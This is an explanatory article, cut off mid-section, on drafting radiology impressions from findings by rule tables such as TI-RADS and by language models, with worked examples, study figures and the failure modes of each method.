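# Automatic Generation of Radiology Impressions from Structured Findings and Its Effect on Reporting Time

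## What is a radiology impression, and which part of writing it can be automated?

In a radiology report, a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in medical imaging, records what a scan shows and what it means for the patient. The findings describe the images, usually organ by organ, with sizes and positions. The impression is a short closing section that gives the main conclusions and, often, advice on what to do next. Many European radiologists call it the conclusion. *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions* (Phadke, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 CT reports on cancer patients, in which the radiologists' own impressions averaged 41 words in about three points.

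Software can now draft the impression from the findings. Some programs apply fixed rules to the entries in a template. Others use a language model, a program trained on text that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. In both cases, the radiologist edits and signs the draft. How much of the work can be automated depends on what goes into an impression and on the format of the findings the software receives.

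### From the images to the signed report

The radiologist starts from the request, in which the doctor who ordered the scan should give the symptoms and the question to answer. The radiologist then goes through the images, compares them with any earlier scans, and dictates the findings to speech recognition software. Dictation remains the usual way to produce clinical reports of all kinds, according to *Multispecialty Enterprise Imaging Workgroup Consensus on Interactive Multimedia Reporting*, a white paper by two health-informatics societies. In some departments, the radiologist instead fills in a template by choosing entries from lists. The radiologist adds the impression last, then proofreads and signs the report. In teaching hospitals, a trainee often writes a preliminary version, which a senior colleague checks later.

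The *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, which the American College of Radiology last revised in 2025, suggests that a report start with details of the patient and the examination, followed by the clinical information. The body then covers the technique, the findings, any limits on image quality and a comparison with earlier scans. Unless the report is brief, it should end with an impression that gives a specific diagnosis when possible, a differential diagnosis (a list of possible diagnoses) when appropriate, and suggestions for follow-up or further tests. Guidelines in other countries are similar. *Enhancing clinician and patient understanding of radiology reports* compares six guidelines, five of which call for a conclusion and a differential diagnosis.

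### An invented chest CT

The report below is made up. The scan is a CT pulmonary angiogram, which uses a contrast dye to make the lung arteries bright. A pulmonary embolism, a clot lodged in one of those arteries, appears as a dark gap that radiologists call a filling defect.

> Request: 61-year-old with sudden breathlessness since yesterday. Pulmonary embolism?
>
> Comparison: chest CT 14 months earlier.
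>
> Findings: Breathing motion blurs the lower parts of the lungs. Small filling defect in a subsegmental artery of the right lower lobe, at the level of the motion; may be artefact. No filling defect in the main, lobar or segmental arteries. Right ventricle not enlarged. Solid nodule in the left upper lobe, 9 mm, not present on the earlier scan. No enlarged lymph nodes. No fluid around the lungs. Gallstones; gallbladder wall not thickened.
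>
> Impression:
>
> 1. Possible small embolus in the right lower lobe, but breathing motion could produce the same appearance. No embolus in the larger arteries. Suggest repeating the scan if clinical suspicion remains.
>
> 2. New 9 mm solid nodule in the left upper lobe; early lung cancer is possible. Suggest PET/CT, tissue sampling, or repeat CT at 3 months.

The findings contain nine or ten separate observations, and the impression includes only a few. The radiologist chose to leave out the gallstones because they do not explain the breathlessness and the gallbladder shows no sign of inflammation. Another careful radiologist might add them as a last line. Neither version is wrong, so it is hard to score a draft impression fairly against a single reference text.

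The impression also uses a different order. Findings tend to follow the anatomy, but this impression starts with the embolus, even though it is the least certain item. The embolus comes first because it answers the referring doctor's question and because a clot can harm the patient within hours, while the nodule can wait a few weeks.

The vocabulary also moves from appearance to disease, for example from "filling defect", which describes an image, to "embolus", which describes a condition in the patient. Health Imaging's *Creating a better radiology report* summarises a guide by Michael Hartung and colleagues, which advises radiologists to keep facts in the findings and save interpretation for the impression. Practice is looser. The American College of Radiology notes that interpretations may appear anywhere in a report, and the invented findings include one, "may be artefact". This matters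 for software because a program can carry over doubt that the radiologist has already put in the findings, but if they contain only "small filling defect", the program has to add the doubt itself or the impression will omit it.

Omitting this doubt could harm the patient, who may take blood thinners for months after a false diagnosis of embolism. Motion artefacts can mimic an embolus (*Auto-Detection of Motion Artifacts on CT Pulmonary Angiograms*). The 2025 consensus statement *Optimal approach to performing and reporting computed tomography angiography*, from a working group of the European Society of Cardiology, advises repeating a scan whose quality is too poor for a diagnosis, to avoid both under- and overtreatment. The first suggestion in the impression follows this advice. In *The rules of actionable reporting*, the Bristol radiologist McCoubrie (2026) distinguishes this kind of doubt,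 which the reader can act on, from hedging, by which he means vague wording that lets the radiologist avoid commitment.

The word "new" in the second point comes from comparing this scan with the earlier one. A 9 mm nodule that had looked the same for years would cause little concern. The advice that follows comes from a table published by the Fleischner Society (2017), a group of chest-imaging specialists. For a single solid nodule over 8 mm, the society recommends considering CT, PET/CT (which shows how actively tissue takes up a radioactive tracer) or tissue sampling at 3 months, even in a low-risk patient. The same patient would need no routine follow-up for a nodule under 6 mm.

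Radiologists disagree about how firmly to word such advice. McCoubrie cites Hartung and colleagues, who prefer soft phrases such as "may consider" outside clear-cut cases and emergencies, to leave the referring doctor room to decide. He also cites evidence that referrers follow advice more often when the radiologist words it in absolute terms. A program that drafts recommendations has to settle on how firmly to word them.

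From the findings alone, a program can attempt to select, reorder and rephrase the text, and to look up the advice for a solid nodule of a given size. Other parts of the impression depend on information outside the findings. The question about embolism is in the request, and facts that change the advice, such as a known cancer, may be only in the patient's record. A program that receives only text can't take another look at the blurred artery in the images, as the radiologist could. A careful radiologist would also telephone the referring team about a possible embolus and note the call in the report, but the findings don't show whether anyone made that call.

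### Who reads the impression

Kassab, Bailly and colleagues (2026), in *How do non-radiologist physicians read and use the radiology report?*, surveyed French physicians about CT and MRI reports, and 1,253 answered. The conclusion received the top importance rating, meaning that they always read it, from 81% of respondents, and the findings received it from 37.5%. The paper's headline figure is that 60.3% read the whole report, but this combines the 28.5% who read all of it with the 31.8% who go on to the findings depending on what the conclusion contains. A further 17.4% read only the conclusion. For about half of the respondents, the impression is either all they read or what determines whether they read further.

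The survey has weaknesses. Only 7.4% of the physicians who received it replied, 71% of those were under 35, and people may flatter themselves about how carefully they read. Smaller surveys point the same way, though. In *Decoding collaboration obstacles*, a 2026 survey about neuroradiology reports, 23 of 59 clinicians focused mainly on the impression. In *Survey on the radiology report at Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital*, from South Africa, 29 of 146 clinicians agreed that they read only the closing comment. (The paper's running text gives 67.1%, which its own table shows to be the share who disagreed.)

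Kassab and colleagues found that 55.7% of physicians copy the impression word for word into the patient's record, as do 88.9% of emergency physicians. Among surgeons, about a third copy it, and a third prefer to look at the images without the report. When the impression is copied, the next doctor to read the record sees it without the findings that could reveal an error in it.

Patients also read radiology reports. When one large US health system began releasing reports to patients as soon as radiologists signed them, the share of reports that patients opened before the ordering doctor rose from 18.5% to 44.0%, according to a study by Nelly Tan and colleagues reported in Imaging Technology News (2024). Few patients can check an impression against the findings.

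A finding left out of the impression may not be followed up. *Follow-up of incidental pulmonary nodules and the radiology report* (2014) reviewed 1,000 CT pulmonary angiograms from an emergency department, the same kind of scan as in the invented example, and identified 96 patients with a lung nodule that needed follow-up under the Fleischner guidelines. Only 28 of them got it, and none of the 12 whose nodule appeared only in the findings did. Twelve is a small number, and radiologists may have left the less worrying nodules out of the impression. Even when the report contained explicit follow-up instructions, only 19 of 65 patients got their follow-up. An error in the impression reaches nearly every reader, while one that appears only in the findings will often go unnoticed.

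### From free dictation to coded fields

How easily software can read the findings depends on how the radiologist entered them. In free dictation, the nodule is described in a sentence somewhere in a paragraph. With fixed headings, the same sentence appears under "Lungs". With coded fields, the radiologist picks "solid" from a list, types 9 into a box marked in millimetres, and picks the lobe and "new" from two more lists. A program can then compare the 9 directly with the 8 mm threshold. With free dictation or fixed headings, it must first work out from the prose that there is a nodule, that the 9 is its size, and that "not present on the earlier scan" means new.

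Researchers use "structured" for both of the later stages. *Redefining the structure of structured reporting in radiology* (Nobel, Kok and Robben, 2020) proposes calling a template with fixed headings or a fixed order "structured layout" and reserving "structured content" for menus, pick lists and similar tools that insert the content itself. The finished reports can look identical, but only structured content leaves data that software can extract with minimal effort.

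In the looser sense, nearly all radiology reports are structured, since almost all already have headed sections, as the European Society of Radiology observes in its 2018 *ESR paper on structured reporting in radiology*. *Structured reporting in radiology* (Nobel, van Geel and Robben, 2021) reviewed 63 studies of structured reporting and found that 44 concerned layout and 19 concerned content. The division is rough, because one of the 44 layout studies, *Structured reports of pelvic magnetic resonance imaging in primary endometrial cancer* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2019), describes a template close to the coded end of the range. It offers standard entries and generates the impression automatically from them, with text boxes for the radiologist's additions. Even a template labelled "high structure" may not have coded fields. In *Consistency in knee MRI reporting templates*, the label means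 a template with itemised headings.

A reporting system may take coded entries but send out the finished report as plain text. *Multispecialty Enterprise Imaging Workgroup Consensus on Interactive Multimedia Reporting* warns that only software that interprets language can then recover the data elements. To use the codes, a drafting program has to run before that conversion.

Most findings are never coded. For *ESR paper on structured reporting in radiology* (2023), an update of the 2018 statement, Pinto dos Santos, Kotter and colleagues informally surveyed radiologists in several countries about local practice. Those in Germany described routine reporting as mainly free dictation, although the national society publishes templates. In Sweden, most reports on rectal cancer were free text despite a dedicated template. A plausible explanation is that menus force radiologists to look at the form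 when they want to look at the images. Rule-based drafting, including scoring systems such as TI-RADS for thyroid nodules, can therefore use coded fields in only a minority of reports, whereas language models can start from ordinary dictation.

### Draft impressions and draft reports

A program that writes an impression works from text, while other programs start from the images and draft the whole report, findings included. The two are easy to confuse, partly because surveys group them together. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a 2026 review, puts tools that tidy or structure report text under the same heading as neural networks that write reports from images. Phadke and colleagues, several of whom work for Rad AI, a company that sells impression software, note that most evaluations of AI in radiology reporting have looked at entire AI-generated reports. Those results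 are a poor guide to impression drafting, because a program that works from images has to detect a nodule before it can write about it. A draft report could also save more time, since it could replace most of the dictation, while a draft impression replaces only the last few sentences.

When a program drafts the impression, the radiologist still reads the images, and the draft depends entirely on the accuracy of the findings. If the radiologist who read the invented scan had overlooked the nodule, the findings would not mention it, and the program would produce a fluent impression about a possible embolus with nothing to suggest an omission. If speech recognition had dropped the "No" before "filling defect in the main, lobar or segmental arteries", a draft faithful to the findings would report large clots. The radiologist might catch that error, because such a serious finding at the top of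 the impression is hard to overlook.

Templates cause a less obvious version of the same problem. The template that Liu and colleagues tested has normal or common results already ticked, and McCoubrie lists erroneous statements left over from a template as a known fault of structured reports. If the radiologist forgets to change a ticked "normal", the software that writes the impression will process it as an observation.

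## How can rules turn structured fields into an impression?

Rule-based drafting is the oldest way to generate an impression with software. The program uses a table of rules to assign each finding to a category based on its coded fields. Each category has a prewritten sentence and often a recommendation, which the program copies into the draft impression along with the measurements, without composing any text itself.

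The method needs a good rule table, and professional societies have published one for some findings. The American College of Radiology (ACR) has a family of reporting systems whose names end in RADS, for "Reporting and Data System". Most combine a fixed vocabulary, a set of categories and an algorithm for estimating risk. The thyroid system, TI-RADS, is easy to work through by hand because its algorithm just adds up points.

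### A thyroid nodule, step by step

Ultrasound finds thyroid nodules in up to 68% of adults, and most are benign. Doctors therefore need to choose which ones to biopsy by fine-needle aspiration, which draws out cells through a thin needle. *ACR Thyroid Imaging, Reporting and Data System (TI-RADS)* (Tessler, Middleton and colleagues, 2017) provides a scoring table for this choice. The radiologist fills in five fields, and each entry is worth points.

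| Field | Entries and points |
|---|---|
| Composition | Cystic or spongiform 0; mixed cystic and solid 1; solid 2 |
| Echogenicity (brightness compared with nearby tissue) | Anechoic (black) 0; brighter or equal 1; hypoechoic (darker) 2; very hypoechoic 3 |
| Shape | Wider than tall 0; taller than wide 3 |
| Margin | Smooth or ill-defined 0; lobulated or irregular 2; growing beyond the thyroid 3 |
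| Echogenic foci (bright spots; add all that apply) | None, or large comet-tail artefacts 0; coarse calcifications 1; rim calcifications 2; tiny bright points 3 |

The total gives a level from TR1 to TR5, and the level and the nodule's largest diameter together determine the advice.

| Points | Level | Biopsy from | Repeat ultrasound from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | TR1, benign | never | never |
| 2 | TR2, not suspicious | never | never |
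| 3 | TR3, mildly suspicious | 2.5 cm | 1.5 cm |
| 4 to 6 | TR4, moderately suspicious | 1.5 cm | 1.0 cm |
| 7 or more | TR5, highly suspicious | 1.0 cm | 0.5 cm |

Suppose the radiologist enters a nodule of 1.6 cm that is solid (2 points), hypoechoic (2), wider than tall (0) and smooth (0), without echogenic foci (0). The sum is 4, so the level is TR4. Since 1.6 cm is above the 1.5 cm threshold, the program selects the biopsy sentence and prints something like this:

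> Solid hypoechoic nodule in the right lobe, 1.6 cm. ACR TI-RADS 4, moderately suspicious. Recommend fine-needle aspiration.

At 1.4 cm, the same nodule would get repeat ultrasounds after 1, 2, 3 and 5 years, and at 0.9 cm it would get neither a biopsy nor repeat ultrasounds. The table is nearly ten years old but still current. The review *Comparative Diagnostic Accuracy of the American College of Radiology Thyroid Imaging Reporting* (Buckley, Karoratna and Cushing, November 2026) gives the same point total for TR5 and the same biopsy thresholds.

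Most nodules that reach TR4 are benign. In the data that Tessler's committee used, from more than 3,000 nodules with a proven diagnosis, the cancer risk was 5% to 20% at TR4 and at least 20% at TR5. Buckley and colleagues found two studies, totaling 2,786 nodules, that allowed an exact check of TR5. It included 86.1% and 88.2% of the cancers and excluded 90.3% and 87.5% of the benign nodules. These figures come from human readers using the published table, and a program that applies the table correctly to the same entries has the same accuracy.

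Even here, a program needs more than addition and lookup. A spongiform nodule scores 0 whatever else the radiologist enters, because the bright spots inside it are probably the walls of tiny cysts. A program that only added up the fields would give it at least 3 points. Tessler and colleagues also advise biopsy of no more than two nodules per patient, chosen by points rather than size, and follow-up of no more than four. The program therefore has to score every nodule before it can write any recommendation.

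### Liver lesions and lung nodules

LI-RADS, the equivalent system for the liver, covers patients at risk of hepatocellular carcinoma, a liver cancer. Its category LR-5 means the lesion is definitely this cancer. According to *What proportion of LI-RADS 5 observations reported in clinical practice* (Ghadimi, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2022), the category depends on combinations of five major features: the lesion's size, its growth, a visible capsule, strong uptake of contrast dye in the early phase of the scan, and washout, which means the lesion later looks darker than the surrounding liver. The radiologist can enter most of these as yes or no, so a program can look up the combination. RadioGyan's free *LI-RADS 2024 Calculator for CT/MRI, CEUS, US and Treatment Response* does this and returns the category, the recommended management and a report to paste into dictation software.

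In some templates, each click by the radiologist adds sentences from predefined text blocks. *Structured Reporting Using CEUS LI-RADS for the Diagnosis of Hepatocellular Carcinoma (HCC)* describes a decision tree of this kind for liver ultrasound, in which the radiologist can also add remarks by hand. *Structured Reporting in the Characterization of Renal Cysts by Contrast-Enhanced Ultrasound (CEUS)* applies the same software to kidney cysts.

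For lung nodules, Kapoor, Lacson and colleagues, in *Physician agreement with recommendations contained in a national guideline*, rewrote the Fleischner Society's 2017 advice as 18 IF-THEN statements. The conditions are the nodule's size, whether it is solid, whether there are others, and, for solid nodules, the patient's risk of cancer. The new 9 mm nodule in the invented chest CT falls under the rules for single solid nodules over 8 mm, which give the same advice for low-risk and high-risk patients, so the program needs only the coded findings. For a single solid nodule under 6 mm, it would also need the patient's risk, because a low-risk patient needs no routine follow-up while a high-risk patient has the option of a CT at 12 months. Facts that affect risk, such as smoking history, are rarely in the findings, so the program has to get them from the patient's record, ask the radiologist,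 or print the advice for both risk levels.

The program also has to check that the Fleischner guideline covers the patient. According to *Navigating pulmonary nodules* (2026), the guideline excludes patients who have a history of cancer, are under 35 or have a suppressed immune system. Without a field for these exclusions, the program could give a cancer patient reassuring advice that doesn't apply to them.

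### Codes that stand for phrases

A simpler method skips the category and lets the radiologist choose each sentence with a short code. Karpouzou, Mylonakis and colleagues (2012), in *A Diagnostic Electronic Reporting Framework Proposal Using Preassigned Automated Coded Phrases*, tested this on chest X-rays at a university hospital department in Athens. They collected the 58 phrases, including recommendations, that the department's radiologists had used most in the second half of 2004, and gave each a code of a few letters and numbers. The radiologist wrote the codes on a draft, and a typist entered them into a word processor that expanded them into full text.

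Of 9,252 typed reports from 2005, 80.7% consisted entirely of coded phrases and 10.8% needed additional text. In the remaining 8.4%, the radiologists couldn't use the codes. The average report contained about four phrases. Chest X-ray reports are among the most repetitive in radiology, so these percentages are probably close to the best that a list of 58 phrases could achieve.

Writing and typing took 14 seconds per 100 letters with codes, against 211 seconds when the radiologist wrote a full draft and a typist copied it. For a report of average length, that is half a minute against seven and a half minutes. The saving is a poor guide to what a modern department would gain, because speech recognition has replaced handwriting and typists. The timings also exclude the time to make the diagnosis, and the reports that fitted the codes were presumably easier. The proportion of reports that the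 codes could cover is more useful today than the time saved.

### Guideline text inside the reporting software

Radiologists often don't remember published guidelines in detail. In the simulated reading study *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, unaided radiologists gave the correct Fleischner advice in 94 of 140 assessments. On some cases all 20 readers were right, but on two others only 6 were. In a survey of 28 radiologists at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, 57% said they faced no barriers to using guideline advice on ovarian lesions. Forgotten details and poor access to the guideline made up more than 80% of the barriers that respondents named, according to Health Imaging's *CDS, education improves guideline adherence for CT-detected incidental ovarian lesions*. Software that looks up the rule and inserts the text could remove both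 obstacles.

Massachusetts General Hospital built such a tool for lung nodules found incidentally on abdominal CT. The radiologist opens it from an icon at the dictation workstation, and it inserts the recommendation for a nodule of that size into the report. Ridley's *Decision support aids follow-up of incidental lung nodules* describes results that Michael Lu presented in 2013. The researchers compared 268 patients from before the tool was introduced with 141 from afterward, and counted how often the recommendations matched the department's guideline.

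| Group | Advice matched the guideline |
|---|---|
| Before the tool | 50% |
| After, all patients | 65% |
| After, radiologist used the tool | 96% |
| After, radiologist did not use it | 45% |

The 96% is impressive, but it comes from only 57 patients whose radiologists chose to open the tool. The study wasn't randomised, so those radiologists may have been more careful anyway or had simpler cases. Still, radiologists who didn't use the tool did about as well as the whole department had done before, which suggests that the tool explains much of the difference. The department's overall gain was limited to 15 percentage points because radiologists used the tool for only 40% of eligible patients.

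NYU Langone Medical Center took a less automatic approach, with flow charts for ovarian cysts that open from the dictation software. Ridley reports in *Radiologist decision support may cut unnecessary studies* that adherence rose from 98 of 197 cases to 111 of 139. However, the researchers judged the earlier reports against a national guideline and the later ones against local recommendations, which the hospital's specialists had written partly to suit local practice, so some of the rise may come from easier rules.

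Randomised evidence is scarcer. The systematic review *Interventions to Improve Adherence to Clinical Guidelines* includes one trial in which 42 of 44 clinicians with a concise guideline at hand followed the Fleischner advice, compared with 29 of 41 without it. The participants worked in internal and family medicine, so the trial supports showing the rule at the right moment but doesn't test an automatic impression.

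All of these studies measure whether the advice matches a guideline, not whether the patient then gets the recommended scan. *The chain of adherence for incidentally detected pulmonary nodule* found that, among US veterans, follow-up matched the Fleischner guideline in 52.0% of cases when the radiologist's report did, and in 11.6% when it didn't. Correct text seems to help a lot, although departments that write correct reports may also be better at arranging scans. Even with a correct report, about half of the patients did not get the recommended follow-up.

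Companies now sell this function. *The FIND Program* describes two Michigan hospitals where guidance tools in the dictation program PowerScribe also send findings to software that tracks follow-up. Rad AI's *Automated Impressions, Built for Your Existing Workflow* advertises a product that automatically inserts guideline advice on lung nodules, thyroid nodules and aortic aneurysms. The product starts from dictated findings, and the page gives no error rate for extracting a nodule's size and type from them.

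### The same entries give the same draft

Fixed rules always produce the same impression from the same entries, and a radiologist who doubts a sentence can trace it to the entries and rules that produced it. In the thyroid example, "Recommend fine-needle aspiration" comes from the TR4 row and a diameter of 1.6 cm, and TR4 comes from two entries worth two points each, so the radiologist has only a few things to check. A hospital can also test the whole table before use by running through the possible entries and comparing the output with the guideline.

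The entries are less consistent, because radiologists can describe the same nodule differently. In *Observation Variation in Ultrasonography Assessment of Thyroid Nodules*, three experienced clinicians independently scored 345 thyroid images. Their kappa for agreement on the TI-RADS level was only 0.23 to 0.29, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. *Evaluating diagnostic accuracy and agreement of TI-RADS scoring in thyroid nodules* cites two meta-analyses with higher pooled kappas of 0.54 and 0.51. Either level of disagreement can change the advice. If a second radiologist sees the 1.6 cm nodule as equal in brightness to the surrounding tissue, it scores 3 instead of 4 and falls to TR3. The advice then changes from a biopsy to a repeat ultrasound, even though both drafts follow the rules correctly.

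Radiologists can also disagree about liver lesions. The Radiological Society of North America shows MRI scans of a 21 mm lesion that the radiologist on duty had categorised as LR-5 (definite hepatocellular carcinoma). One research reader classed it as LR-M (likely cancer of uncertain type) and another as LR-2 (probably benign).

With coded fields, a program can withhold the draft impression until every required field has an entry, whereas free dictation gives no warning when the radiologist forgets to mention something. The TI-RADS table includes an entry for ill-defined margins, so that field never has to be left blank, and it assigns default points to features that the radiologist can't make out, such as the composition of a heavily calcified nodule. Software should store "cannot determine" separately from a blank, because a blank may mean that the radiologist didn't look.

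Radiology Business reports that, at one institution, 18.4% of free-text reports gave a LI-RADS category, compared with 98.3% of 180 reports written with a liver template. The researchers thought that many of their radiologists hadn't been using LI-RADS before, so part of the increase reflects radiologists adopting the system rather than remembering to report the category.

### Where the rules run out

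A template covers the findings its designers expected. Cancer Care Ontario (2020) provides a thyroid template with a slot for additional findings, which by default reads "no other abnormality demonstrated". If the radiologist types something else there, the program has no rule for it and can only copy the text into the impression or leave it out. The invented chest CT is harder because its filling defect could be a motion artefact. A template might offer only "yes" or "no" for embolus, and either answer would lose that doubt, which is the most important part of the impression.

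Combinations of entries are a deeper problem. The five TI-RADS fields alone allow about a thousand, although some can't occur in a real nodule. Adding points reduces these to five levels, but it treats each feature as if its meaning didn't depend on the others, a limitation that Tessler and colleagues acknowledge. The alternative is to define typical patterns, as the American Thyroid Association does, but real nodules don't always fit one. In a study that Tessler and colleagues cite, the association's patterns failed to classify 3.4% of 1,293 nodules, and 18.2% of those unclassified nodules were malignant. Writing rules for whole impressions would involve the same choice on a larger scale, because the rules would have to rank findings from different organs and determine which ones to omit, whereas published tables handle one kind of finding at a time.

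For LI-RADS reports, ACR's *Chapter 14 Reporting* advises radiologists to describe only a limited number of lesions when cancer is widespread, since a full list can make the report harder to understand. A program that wrote one sentence for each lesion would go against this advice, even if every sentence were correct.

A program can reject an impossible value, such as a thyroid nodule of 16 metres, but it will use a wrong value that is plausible. If the radiologist types 0.6 instead of 1.6 cm, the example nodule is still TR4, but the draft recommends neither biopsy nor follow-up. Nothing in the wording would look odd, because it is the standard sentence for a small TR4 nodule.

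Rule tables also go out of date, at different rates. *ACR Lung-RADS v2022* (2024) describes how ACR revised its lung-screening system in 2019 and again in 2022, changing size thresholds and adding new types of nodule. ACR's breast-imaging system got a new manual in 2025. Sometimes the inputs change while the table stays the same. McIntosh (2026), in *A new framework for pulmonary nodules*, reports that the Fleischner Society has updated its definition of nodule size. A template that still uses the old measurement would then enter the wrong size into a correct table. Central software makes updating easier because one corrected table reaches every radiologist at once, but someone still has to notice the change and make the correction.

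Even current tables can lead to different recommendations for the same nodule. The European thyroid system, EU-TIRADS, puts a nodule in its highest category for a single suspicious feature, such as an irregular margin, and generally advises biopsy from 1.0 cm. For a solid 1.2 cm nodule that is as bright as its surroundings and has an irregular margin, the European rules call for a biopsy. ACR's table gives the same nodule 5 points, which places it in TR4 and leads to a repeat ultrasound. Hospitals have to choose, and local experts may not like either option. When Kapoor and colleagues showed nine specialists at their own hospital the 18 Fleischner rules, on average 48.2% of them accepted a rule without changes. Agreement was 76.2% for large nodules and 30.3% for small and medium ones. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests one reason why radiologists override correct guideline text.

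Filling in the fields also takes work. One template in the review by Nobel and colleagues, for whole-body CT in forensic medicine, had 108 compulsory items. Few radiologists would accept that for a routine scan, and the low use of the Massachusetts General tool suggests that even one extra click is too much for some. Software can reduce the work by filling some fields automatically, as it does for bone-density scans and knee MRI, but overriding a suggestion may add work. In their abstract *AI-Assisted Decision Support and Radiologist Efficiency in CT Lung Cancer Screening*, Munavar Ali, Moriarity and Charron (2026) found that radiologists who disagreed with the software spent longer dictating because they had to complete additional documentation, which makes it quicker to accept the software's answer than to correct it.

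## How do language models write an impression from findings?

Unlike a rule table, a language model composes its own sentences, so it can handle combinations of findings that no template designer foresaw. But the radiologist can no longer trace each sentence of the draft to an entry in the findings and a rule. How closely the draft follows the findings depends on how developers trained or instructed the model, and they have tried several designs since 2018.

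### What the model receives

Developers first choose which parts of the report to give the model. Serapio, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024) used the exam type, clinical history, comparison and findings in *An open-source fine-tuned large language model for radiological impression generation*. Phadke and colleagues used the findings, indication and imaging protocol. A model given only the findings of the invented chest CT would not have the age of the earlier scan or the question about embolism, though the filling defects would be a strong hint of that question.

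The other sections matter most when the findings leave something out. In an example from *Learning to Summarize Radiology Findings* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2018), the findings describe a normal ankle without giving the side, which appears only in the background section. A network given only the findings wrote "normal right ankle", while one also given the background correctly wrote "normal radiographs of the left ankle".

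Clinical information seems to improve the diagnosis itself less. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Diagnostic Value of Clinical Information for Large Language Models*, gave three general-purpose models the findings of 301 patients whose liver, lung or breast disease had been diagnosed through surgery. They added the patient's complaint or history, then the laboratory results. For liver disease, the share of correct diagnoses rose from 64–68% to 72–76%, but the gain wasn't statistically significant, and the lung and breast cases showed no consistent gain. The radiologists who wrote the findings presumably knew the history, so it may already have shaped the text the models received.

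A language model takes in text, so coded fields must first be converted to text. The simplest way is to join each field's label to its entry, which turns the nodule into "Nodule: solid; 9 mm; left upper lobe; new". The review *Chatbots in Radiology* notes that models such as ChatGPT can draft impressions from structured data as well as from prose. But the conversion loses some of the benefit of coding, because a rule compares 9 with 8 as numbers, whereas a language model's advice on a 9 mm nodule depends on patterns in its training data and on its instructions. A hospital that wants exact guideline advice could use the rule table to choose that sentence and the model to write the rest. The converted text should also mark empty fields as "not assessed", because the model cannot distinguish a missing observation from an unremarkable one if the field is left out.

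### Learning from past reports

Before training, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The training data are pairs of findings and impressions from old reports. At every position in the radiologist's impression, the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next, and the training program checks how much probability it gave to the token that the radiologist actually used. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Automatic Summarization of Radiology Reports through Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, write out this objective. With the sign reversed, so that lower is better, it is:

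$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p_{\theta}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, X)$$

Here $X$ is the findings, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the radiologist's impression, $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it, $m$ is the impression's length, and $\theta$ is the model's adjustable numbers. Suppose the radiologist wrote "No pulmonary embolism" and the model gave the three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 1.02, and a perfect prediction would give 0. The program adjusts $\theta$ in small steps to lower the loss over thousands of reports.

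The loss does not depend on a word's clinical importance. If the model gives the next word in the radiologist's impression a probability of 0.05, that adds 3.0 to the loss, whether the word is "no" or "again". The loss also measures agreement with the radiologist's impression rather than with the findings. Past impressions contain follow-up advice, notes of telephone calls and details that the radiologist saw in the images but left out of the findings. Predicting these also lowers the loss, so a model can learn to write them for patients to whom they don't apply.

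In training, the model always continues from the radiologist's real words, but when it drafts an impression, it continues from its own, so one wrong word early on can lead to errors in the rest. Zhang, Merck and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary*, give this mismatch as one reason to train differently.

### From probabilities to a draft

To write a draft, the program picks a token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It stops when the model produces an end marker or the draft reaches a length limit. Always picking the most likely next token can lead to a poor sentence, so many summarisation systems use beam search. The 2018 Stanford network, for example, extended its five most likely partial impressions at each step and kept the five most likely results.

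Chatbots usually pick tokens partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the model picks the most likely token each time, so the same findings give nearly the same draft. This makes a system easier to test, but if the most likely wording is wrong, the model will repeat the error every time.

### Copying words from the findings

The first of the four main designs is now obsolete. Zhang and colleagues at Stanford trained their 2018 network on X-ray reports from a collection of 87,127 that covered 12 body parts. Its encoder processes the findings word by word and turns them into lists of numbers, and its decoder generates the impression. At each step, a mechanism called attention gives every word of the findings a weight, and the weights add up to 1.

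Networks of that time had a fixed vocabulary, which was a problem for rare medical terms. The Stanford network could therefore either generate a word from its vocabulary or copy one from the findings. The probability of writing a word $w$ next was:

$$P(w) = p_{\text{gen}}\,P_{\text{vocab}}(w) + (1-p_{\text{gen}})\sum_{i:\,x_i=w} a_i$$

At each step, the network computes $p_{\text{gen}}$, the probability of generating a word rather than copying one. $P_{\text{vocab}}(w)$ is the word's probability under the vocabulary, and the sum adds the attention weights $a_i$ at every place where $w$ occurs in the findings. If $p_{\text{gen}}$ is 0.7, the vocabulary gives "effusion" a probability of 0.1, and the word occurs twice in the findings with weights of 0.3 and 0.2, then its probability is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.22, about three times what generating alone would contribute.

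A second encoder handled the background section, and its output fed into every step of the decoder. This raised the copying network's ROUGE-L score from 45.1 with the findings alone to 47.1, while pasting the background in front of the findings lowered it to 44.1. ROUGE-L runs from 0 to 100 and is based on the longest sequence of words that a draft shares, in order, with the radiologist's impression. A few points of ROUGE-L are weak evidence of clinical quality, but the ankle example shows the purpose of the second encoder.

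A copied word always occurs in the findings, but the sentence around it can still be false. In one report from the 2019 paper, airspace disease in the right middle lobe "is no longer evident" according to the findings. The copying network included the disease but left out that it was no longer evident, and wrote an impression about whether it might be pneumonia. In another case, the findings described a shattered humeral head and a likely fracture of the shoulder blade. The draft applied "highly comminuted" (broken into many pieces) to the shoulder blade and left out the humeral head.

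The Stanford team checked 100 drafts against the radiologists' impressions and found that 24 omitted critical information and 8 contained inaccurate or unsupported statements. Their later paper describes this result as factual errors or inconsistencies in about 30% of drafts, which seems to include the omissions. The network also tended to miss follow-up advice, which usually has no counterpart in the findings.

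### A reward for factual agreement

The 2019 paper, presented at a conference in 2020, tried to correct the training objective. One of its examples shows why word overlap is a bad target. The radiologist wrote that a pneumothorax (air around the lung) was present and that effusions (fluid around the lungs) continued. A draft that wrongly began "no pneumothorax" scored 0.77 out of 1 on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, while a correct draft in different words scored 0.44.

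Zhang and colleagues added a fact checker called the CheXpert labeler, a program that uses language rules to decide whether a chest X-ray report mentions each of 14 observations as present or absent. They ran a subset of these labels on the draft and on the radiologist's impression. The factual accuracy of the draft is the share of labels that match:

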